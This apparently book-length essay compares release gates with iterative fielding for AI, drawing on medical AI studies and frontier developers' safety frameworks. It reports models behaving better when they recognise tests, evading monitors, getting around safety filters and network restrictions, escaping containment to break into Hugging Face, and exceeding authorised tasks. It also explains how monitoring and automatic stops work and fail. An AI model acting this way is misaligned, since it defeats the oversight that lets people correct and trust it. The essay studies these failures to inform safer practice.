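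The method would be even harder to apply to general-purpose AI. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such devices go on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would make sense only where monitoring can detect the harms that matter, and detecting the harm from a wrong diagnosis might take years.

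The benefits office could still write a plan of its own, matching the amount of testing to the size of the change.

| Change | What the office requires first |
|---|---|
| Restore the previous version | One manager's approval and a quick check that it uses current benefit rules |
| Correct a date in the list of appeal limits | A second person's check and a test on 50 letters about deadlines |
| Change the assistant's instructions | The full set of test letters, including those that exposed the fault, then a week with twelve clerks |
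| Replace the underlying model | The full release gate, with new evidence |

Restoring the old version needs the fewest checks because the office has to be able to do it within an hour. The quick check still matters, since an old version may contain outdated rules. If the fault is serious and the old version is no longer usable, clerks can write the letters themselves until the supplier has a fix that passes.

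### Conditions for a working loop

A fault continues until someone has discovered, reported and fixed it, so the delays at each step add up. Suppose nobody notices the wrong deadlines in 24 of the office's letters each day for 30 working days. A complaint then takes ten more days to reach the supplier, which needs five to fix the fault. By then the office has sent 45 × 24 = 1,080 wrong letters. If the supplier could fix the fault in one day, the office would still send 984. An automatic check that found the fault on its first day would reduce the total to 6 × 24 = 144, even if the fix still took five days. Finding a fault sooner may therefore protect far more people than releasing an update faster, although developers often advertise the speed of their updates.

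For the feedback loop to work, someone must be able to recognise the failure soon enough for a fix to prevent most of the harm. If users can't recognise it, the developer needs audits or monitoring to detect it. Reports have to reach people who can see enough of the surrounding conversation to reproduce the fault, and who have the authority to withdraw the system before they know the cause. The developer must be able to change the copies that people are using, which it can't do reliably once it has published the weights. It also needs tests that detect both the old fault and any new one that the fix introduces.

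Somebody must also be able to remedy the first failures. If the office discovers a wrong deadline in time, it can accept a late appeal or pay the claimant what she lost. But if the first failure kills someone, fixing the system can protect only other people.

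## Failures that neither testing nor use reveals in time

Hidden failures get past a developer's tests and then do serious harm before anyone can report them, or without anyone noticing. For example, an AI system may give a claimant the wrong deadline, and she may blame herself for missing it.

### Three questions about each failure

For each failure a developer can imagine, it can ask whether its tests would reveal the failure before release, whether people would notice it in use soon enough to act, and whether those affected could tolerate the first occurrence. The table's examples come from the benefits office.

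| Would tests show it? | Would people notice it in use soon enough? | Is the first occurrence tolerable? | What suits it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Either approach, whichever costs less | A clumsy greeting |
| Yes | No | Yes | A gate | Wrong deadlines in ordinary letters |
| Yes | Yes or no | No | A gate | The assistant deletes the payment records |
| No | Yes | Yes | Iterative fielding | Clerks find long drafts hard to check |
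| No | No | Yes | Neither | Clerks slowly forget the benefit rules |
| No | Yes or no | No | Neither | A criminal uses an unsuspected ability of the model to empty the payments account |

A release gate can stop any failure that testing reveals, and it matters most when users would miss the failure or could not recover from it. Iterative fielding suits failures that appear only in real use, as long as people notice them quickly and the early cases do little damage.

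Neither testing nor use reveals the failures in the last two rows in time. If clerks forget the rules, no single letter does much harm, but thousands of bad letters may go out before anyone notices the decline. If a criminal empties the payments account, everybody notices at once, but too late to prevent the loss.

The answers can change, because a gate or iterative fielding may work once somebody invents a test for a failure or a way to spot it in use. The table cannot include failures that nobody has imagined, and the developer's main protection against those is to limit exposure.

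### Harm that arrives late

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can become cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who regularly use such a program perform when it is off.

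Four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced an AI program in late 2021, then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the program in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the program. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

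| Period and method | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the program off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the program on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). A manager who looked only at the later period would conclude that the program helped, because doctors found more with it on than off. But the detection rate was 28.4 percent before the program arrived and 25.3 percent with it on, although that difference could be due to chance.

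If using a product makes people worse at working without it, the group without it in an A/B test is no longer a fair control. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this loss of skill may explain part of the benefit in earlier randomised trials, in which the share of examinations that found adenomas was on average 8.1 percentage points higher with AI than without.

Ordinary feedback would hardly ever reveal such a decline. A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma gets good news, and any cancer may take years to appear. By then, nobody is likely to connect it with a program that was off during the examination. The supplier's logs don't show the decline either, because they cover only examinations with the program on. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

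The study does not prove that AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, so doctors may have been busier and their patients may have been different. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

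The decline was also uneven. If male and female doctors had each kept their earlier detection rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more of the 648 patients. About 26 of those 40 were patients of the study's five female doctors, whose detection rate had started unusually high, so part of their decline may have been a return to normal. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

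Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had an AI program, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the program and 27.2 percent after they gave it up, a difference that could easily be chance. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the two results would be compatible if the loss of skill is temporary. A study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unassisted detection, and an editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the findings reassuring. But the study ran for three years, and doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons.

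*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study and reasonably treats it as an early signal. This evidence justifies measuring doctors' unaided performance wherever hospitals introduce such a program, but it does not yet support a general claim that AI makes doctors worse.

The most direct substitute for feedback is long follow-up. According to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, large studies such as ACCEPT, the trial in which the Polish centres took part, will be essential for finding out whether better detection leads to fewer cancers and deaths. Such a trial can measure the harm that matters, but it protects few of the people exposed before the results arrive, and the supplier may have replaced the program several times by then.

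Measuring an intermediate result, such as the adenoma detection rate, gives an earlier warning, but this helps only if the result predicts the final harm. Small changes are also hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 27 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a researcher would need about 31,000 examinations from each period. A fall from 28 to 22 percent would require about 800 from each. A study the size of the Polish one could therefore miss a small loss of skill, which might still matter in a country that does hundreds of thousands of examinations.

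The benefits office could have every clerk write letters without the assistant one day a month and compare the errors with those from before the pilot. This takes little effort, but the office has to record the error rate before it releases the assistant. If it waits until somebody suspects a problem, the assistant will already have affected every clerk.

### Harm that only a comparison reveals

US health systems use commercial algorithms to pick patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care.

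An algorithm can do this even when all its predictions are correct. Suppose hospitals spend $1,000 a year per chronic illness on patients in group A and $600 on those in group B, who find it harder to get appointments. The algorithm predicts everyone's costs perfectly and selects patients for help if they will cost more than $6,000 a year. Patients in group A need more than six illnesses to qualify and those in group B need more than ten, so a patient with eight illnesses gets help in group A but not in group B.

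The algorithm would score perfectly on a test of how well it predicts costs. Its real counterpart also looked good until researchers compared its scores with patients' health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that cost appeared to be an effective substitute for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. But the racial disparity was large, and correcting it would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

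The people affected could not have reported the problem. A patient with eight illnesses does not know that someone with seven was selected, and a doctor sees too few patients to notice the pattern. Later data can even seem to support the algorithm's choice. If the patient in group B gets no extra help, the hospital spends little on her the next year, as the algorithm predicted. Retraining it on those costs would preserve the bias. OpenAI made a related mistake when it treated users' thumbs-up ratings as evidence that GPT-4o was helping them.

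Comparing groups is a strong substitute for complaints when the researcher has a measure of harm that does not depend on the algorithm's target, such as the signs of uncontrolled illness that Obermeyer and colleagues used. A developer could make the same comparison on past records before release, which would allow a release gate to catch this otherwise hidden failure.

However, the comparison needs enough cases from each group. Suppose the benefits assistant omits a payment from 2 percent of letters to most claimants, but from 4 percent of letters to claimants who write in a second language. If the second group receives a tenth of the letters, the overall rate is 2.2 percent, and the assistant would pass a gate that allows 2.5 percent.

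An audit of 1,000 random letters would include about 100 to second-language claimants, and those would contain four omissions on average. If the true omission rate for these claimants were 2 percent, the same as for everyone else, the audit would still find four or more omissions in their letters about one time in seven. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the office would need more than 1,100 letters to each group, so it should oversample letters to second-language claimants.

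Checking every group anyone can think of produces false alarms. If the assistant treats everyone equally and the office makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. The office should therefore choose the most plausible groups in advance and check any worrying result on new letters. It may still lack the data it needs, since many organisations avoid recording ethnicity or first language to protect privacy, and it will miss unfair treatment of any group it doesn't think to compare.

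### Behaviour that changes under test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

Suppose a model misuses its access in 1 percent of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, it will misuse its access in one test task per 1,000. If it also mistakes 10 percent of real tasks for tests, it will do so in nine real tasks per 1,000, nine times the rate in testing. Running more tests would only make the estimate of the testing rate more precise, and the rule of three would give false reassurance because it puts an upper bound only on that rate.

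Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. In each of the three commercial model families tested, the newest model scored highest.

These scores depend partly on how researchers word the question. Li and colleagues found that a question that worked well with one model could leave another near chance. Models also tended to judge conversations produced by Claude as more like real use, whichever model was judging. The benchmark corrects for both problems, but it measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model that can do this may never consider whether it is being tested during an actual test.

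Recognising a test matters only if it affects a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, edited models' written reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that these edits changed how often the models took covert actions. It also cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which similar edits had little or no effect on the answers. Awareness doesn't always make a model look safer, either, since Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly in a simulation because it knows that nothing there has consequences.

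Developers usually measure test awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared this count for two Claude models with what the models said when asked afterwards (Donnelly et al.).

| Model | Mentioned a test without prompting | Identified a test when asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
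| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% |

Spontaneous mentions of being tested fell sharply from one model to the next (first column), but the answers models gave when asked afterwards (second column) suggest that awareness rose and the newer model mentioned it less. The count of spontaneous mentions is therefore only a lower limit on awareness. Asking afterwards is also imperfect, because the question may make the model think of tests.

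The 2026 system cards, the safety reports developers publish with their models, have not resolved this. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than its earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on that model's card, reports that two of Anthropic's measures pointed in opposite directions. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length.

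OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. This may well reflect a real improvement, but Astra is also better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there, which could make misbehaviour harder to flag. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

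Real use exposes some of this behaviour. If a model that left files alone in tests deletes a user's files, the user will complain. Monitoring catches other cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions during internal use, in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored replies. Feedback fails when the damage is hard to notice, such as a security flaw in a long program, or when the model also behaves well in use whenever it suspects that someone is watching.

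Examining a model's internal activity might avoid the need to trust its words. A *probe* is a simple formula that turns this activity into a score. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined. This does not establish what a model concluded in any particular conversation, because a probe may react only to how exam questions differ in appearance from chat.

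Donnelly and colleagues tested the methods on a fault they had planted. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then applied several methods to the model's internal activity from before the symbol appeared. These included ten probes, a technique that translates internal activity into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about that activity. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

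This result is discouraging because the trained model reacted mainly to obvious clues. The symbol appeared in 99.7 percent of its answers to MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, but in only 5 percent of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. However, a model trained to hide its awareness may represent it differently from one that stops mentioning tests for other reasons, so the methods might do better or worse on an ordinary model.

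Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and observe the effect, without having to detect awareness in each conversation. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signals associated with awareness of tests. The model then cooperated more with misuse, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little, and its overall rate of misbehaviour stayed below that of two earlier models. Provided that Anthropic suppressed the relevant signals, this supports the claim that the model's good results did not depend mainly on its recognising tests.

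Planted faults are more useful for measuring how well a monitor works. Suppose a monitor finds no misbehaviour in 10,000 tasks. If it catches 90 percent of planted cases, the result is equivalent to fully checking 9,000 tasks, and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour is one in 3,000. But if the model's own misbehaviour is so much subtler that the monitor would catch only 10 percent of it, the limit is about one in 330. OpenAI tried a demanding version of this test by telling Astra to evade its monitors, and Astra sometimes succeeded. A monitor that misses planted faults is clearly inadequate, but one that catches them all may still miss misbehaviour that is harder to detect than any test its developer could devise.

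### When the first occurrence is too much

In iterative fielding, developers use a system's failures to improve it, so the method works only if people can survive and repair those failures. Developers can't rely on it when a failure could lead to a pandemic or a successful attack on a power grid.

A record without disasters doesn't provide much reassurance. Suppose experts consider a yearly risk of 1 percent and one of 5 percent equally likely. After three years without a disaster, the probability that the higher figure is correct falls only from 50 to 47 percent, and after ten years it is still about 40 percent. This calculation assumes a constant risk, but the commentator thezvi argues that the risk from AI is rising as models improve. If so, a record without disasters is even weaker evidence about the risk in the next year.

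Developers therefore try to judge these dangers before release. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds.

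Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached CB-1. It treats Claude Opus 5 as if it had, because the model is more capable than others the company already treats this way. This is sensible, because wrongly assuming that the model has reached CB-1 would mean unnecessary filters for some biologists, while wrongly assuming that it has not could lead to a great many deaths.

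The judgement on CB-2 matters more, because Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed that threshold. On automated tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic had already judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, and it cites other evidence that Mythos 5 is still the stronger of the two in this field. An error in either the earlier judgement or the comparison could make the conclusion about Opus 5 wrong.

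With no failures to learn from, the developer has to argue in advance that the harm is sufficiently unlikely. It might claim that the model lacks the necessary ability, or that safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability. Outsiders can check these claims without waiting for the harm to occur, for instance by testing a version of the model without safeguards or by paying people to try to break them.

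Arguments that rely on several layers of protection are often weaker than they sound. Suppose an attacker must get past three safeguards, each of which fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a single event disables all three one time in 1,000, the true figure is about one in 1,000, and improving any one safeguard hardly changes it. Theft of the model's weights would be such an event. Anthropic's protections for CB-1 include filters, controls on who may bypass them, and a rapid response to new ways around them, and a thief running the model on their own computers would escape all three. Anthropic also lists security against theft, which matters more than its place on the list suggests because the other three protections depend on it.

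An argument of this kind is a weaker substitute than follow-up or a group comparison, because it may leave out the way the harm actually occurs. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the main evidence for the industry's safety cases, so a model that deliberately underperforms in tests could undermine the premise that it lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic describes the remaining catastrophic risk from CB-1 abilities as low but not negligible.

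Near misses provide some feedback. If a bounty hunter gets past a filter, or monitoring detects someone trying to obtain instructions for a weapon, the developer learns about one weakness without a catastrophe. It can then correct its argument and test the fix. But it may learn nothing about attackers who never trigger a warning.

### A gate that nobody can pass

Concern about hidden failures can also delay the release of a useful system indefinitely. No supplier can prove that its product has no failures of a kind that nobody has yet observed, so a gate that required such proof would never open, however much testing the supplier did.

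AI-assisted colonoscopy illustrates how delay can harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, doctors who had done between 100 and 1,000 examinations found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9 percent of patients before they had the program and 39.5 percent while using it, or about 76 more patients per 1,000. Not every extra polyp would have become dangerous, and the trial did not measure cancers, but a regulator that waited ten years for complete proof that doctors keep their skills would withhold a probable benefit from many patients.

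Another reassuring study would not be complete proof either. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change among experienced doctors after the program was removed, but their confidence interval is consistent with a drop of up to 24 percent in the odds of finding a polyp. A larger study would narrow the interval but not reduce it to zero. A gate therefore has to specify how large a decline would matter and over what period, as the update plan for Fibresolve did with its ten-point margin.

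Whether to wait also depends on the size of the possible harm. Suppose the benefits assistant is worth £2 million a year, and the office sees a 5 percent chance of a hidden failure that would do £10 million of damage before anyone found it. The expected loss is £500,000, while a five-year delay to rule the failure out would cost £10 million in lost benefits. If the damage could reach £1 billion, the expected loss would be £50 million and the delay would be worthwhile, assuming that five years of study could rule the failure out. The 5 percent is a guess, but the true chance would have to be 20 times as high to justify the delay in the first case.

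The existing way of working deserves the same scrutiny. Clerks without an assistant may also leave out payments for second-language claimants, and perhaps nobody has ever compared their letters. Requiring the assistant to be free of hidden failures, while assuming that the clerks have none, would leave in place any errors the clerks already make.

Anyone who wants to hold a system back because of a hidden failure should be able to describe how the harm would come about, what evidence would settle the question, and when reviewers will reconsider the decision. If the harm is recoverable, reviewers can require ways to detect it instead of proof that it won't occur. The benefits office could require a record of clerks' unaided accuracy, a list of groups to compare, and a test with planted errors, then allow a limited release. For a harm like an engineered pandemic, the developer should have to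 make its case before any exposure, even if that takes much longer, but it still needs to know which test results would be good enough.

Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the colonoscopy program first to trainees and early-career doctors, because they gain most from it. This would also spare experienced doctors, the only group in which the Polish study could have found a decline. The recommendation leaves open whether trainees who learn with the program become equally good without it. In the Norwegian trial, three of the seven inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations after they stopped using the program, which is too few to tell.

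## The gates frontier AI developers use, from training to release

Some harms are too serious for a developer to wait until they happen to learn about them. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, have therefore based their gates on capability thresholds. OpenAI mostly applied these gates after a model was finished and before customers could use it. After its models broke into another company's systems during an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI began adding gates much earlier in development.

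### Why a more capable model faces a harder gate

The benefits office's gate is a maturity gate, so an assistant that drafts better letters passes more easily. With a capability threshold, by contrast, the better a model does on a test of dangerous ability, the more its developer has to do before going ahead.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people a year try to use a model to break into hospital computers, and the developer will accept at most one extra successful attack every 20 years, or 0.05 a year.

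| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in each attacker's chance of success | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Extra successful attacks a year without safeguards | 0.1 | 5 |
| Share of attempts the safeguards must stop | 50% | 99% |

The stronger model is probably better at everything its customers want, but it needs safeguards that fail 50 times less often. Nobody can measure these quantities well for real models, so developers sort models into a few broad levels.

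OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model has *High* capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and *Critical* capability if it could create unprecedented new ones. Before deploying a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, and the *Preparedness Framework* applies this rule "irrespective of deployment plans". A model that OpenAI never intends to deploy therefore faces a gate only if it reaches the Critical threshold.

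The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI chose these areas because the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Iterative fielding is least suitable for harms that meet the last condition. In 2025 OpenAI put several other dangers, including long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, into separate research categories because they did not yet meet all five conditions.

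OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends whether to deploy a model, test it further or strengthen its protections. The company's leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisers therefore have less power than the benefits office's data protection officer, who can veto a release.

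In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the plan as a complete rewrite. The new version is supposed to combine safeguards for training and deployment. There was no clear sign by early December that OpenAI had published it, although the company had described many of the new safeguards in other documents.

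### An attack during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of some of its models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got around the controls, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says the main model involved was for research only and about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had no plans to release it.

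OpenAI began a security response on 5 July, the day after an internal service that the models were using failed. It did not find the cause of this symptom before the attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents (models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions) were probably responsible.

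No release gate could have prevented this, because nobody was proposing to release the model. The rule for Critical models applies during development, but it probably didn't cover this model either, since OpenAI had judged the similar-sized Sol to be below that threshold. The framework also mainly measured what someone could do with a model, but here the model's own conduct caused the harm. OpenAI had left much of that kind of risk in its research categories.

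The attack also exposed a difficulty with capability thresholds in general. To find out whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, a developer has to let it try, so the developer must decide how securely to contain the model before knowing the result. It would be safer to build the test environment for a model one level more dangerous than the developer expects.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had warned about this 18 months earlier. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can bring unacceptable risks and that even storing a powerful model's weights is dangerous, because someone might steal them. Yet companies did not always complete external safety tests before deploying models internally. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said it had completed them only after broad internal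 deployment. Another said it had finished the tests for scheming, cyberattack skills and the model's awareness of its situation beforehand, but not all the rest.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers the Hugging Face attack a warning, although NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that he thinks it did little tangible damage. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its agents were behind it, and a more capable group of agents could have done much more damage in that time.

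### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or hold back a release. The table is based on the account in 日本時事新聞.

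| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and experiments in isolation | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff do practical work with it | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Alignment, filters and later investigations |

*Alignment* here means the model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm during research, when a model may not have finished its safety training. Researchers also run models in larger groups than customers do. OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematical problem, and nobody could have read everything they did.

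OpenAI therefore relies mainly on containment at this stage. It restricts what each model can reach, runs the work on virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computers, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Groups of its strongest models regularly try to break out. A monitor watches all frontier models during research and can stop the work if one reaches the internet.

This monitoring has already caught one failure, though OpenAI was slow to act on it. On 20 September an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. The monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that, under a rule OpenAI set in August, staff were expected to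 pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. If the rule covered this training run, OpenAI took about five times as long as it allowed.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That speed would have made almost no difference in September if people had taken just as long to decide. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor can now trigger a stop without waiting for a person. This is a bigger improvement, and would have stopped the agent in September after about 16 minutes. OpenAI also designed Control Room to block frontier research models if it fails, so an attacker can't free a model by disabling it.

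These protections' automatic stops will sometimes interrupt harmless work, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That is still small compared with the harm another break-in would cause.

A model leaves isolation when OpenAI's staff begin using it for practical work. It can then reach the internet, staff messages, and the company's source code and internal infrastructure. This stage has far fewer users than a public release, but the model may have much more access than any customer would give it. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI also has the model repeat recorded programming work to see how it tends to behave.

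The same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons apply to staff and the public. Staff who use OpenAI's programming assistant also normally have to run a tool that checks risky actions and refers them back to the user. Monitoring continues for every frontier model, with particular attention to attempts to send confidential data elsewhere. The long-running model that kept working past its restrictions earlier in 2026 shows why this stage needs its own tests.

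Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests for misuse and reviews alerts from internal use. Outsiders also test the most capable models. After release, investigators look for suspicious patterns across accounts, which can reveal an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. This evidence isn't available earlier because no criminal has access before release.

### The decisions these gates produced

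OpenAI stopped or limited its work at least five times between August and October 2026.

| Date | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
| Announced 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack and the early results for Astra |
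| 1–3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra with restricted cyber features | Astra reached the Critical threshold |
| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet |
| Reported 28 September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI kept Astra's workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems. The company reported significant costs and delays to its research, which suggests that the gate had a practical effect on its work.

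The release of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest use of a capability threshold. The public version refuses requests for help with advanced hacking, while a small group of approved testers can use the model's full abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Most customers don't need such help, so OpenAI could restrict it without withholding the model from everyone. OpenAI also separated trusted users from the public when it previewed GPT-5.6, but in that case it limited the whole model to trusted partners.

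This approach depends on safeguards that attackers will keep testing. Attackers could get around them by training another model on Astra's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered this reasoning 54 percent of the time from Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time from a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. These are OpenAI's own tests, and recovering some reasoning is not the same as copying a hacking ability. Even so, a determined competitor or criminal could have learned more from the first version than its restrictions seemed to allow.

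GPT-6.1 Astra failed for a different reason. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do, a behavioral fault that a less capable model could also have. OpenAI had planned a release date but decided not to release the model, which is good evidence that internal testing can stop a commercial launch. The pauses were more often reactions to incidents or doubts about containment than to a threshold, so a framework built around thresholds alone would leave out much of what OpenAI acted on.

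### When a competitor is close behind

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

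The argument for this exception is that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies may end up ahead, and the world may be no safer. But at most one company can have a significant lead. If every developer adopted the same rule, none would have to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest.

OpenAI also has an exception, which lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This exception is narrower because a rival must have released such a system, not merely be close behind. In both cases, the company decides for itself whether the condition is met.

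When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds", internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. At Anthropic, high-risk cases go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest, according to the same overview. All three companies had a named group to consult, but it belonged to the company or its governance structure.

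METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that all the policies it compares set conditions for halting development or deployment and include tests during training, before release and afterwards. The companies commit less firmly to outside oversight, which they say they intend to explore.

In late 2026, Anthropic acted more strictly than its revised promise required. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company put off starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. These steps are substantial but voluntary, and the company could easily reverse them. A binding commitment would give outsiders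 more assurance, because they can't assume that Anthropic will make the same choice when a competitor is about to overtake it.

### Safety cases before training continues

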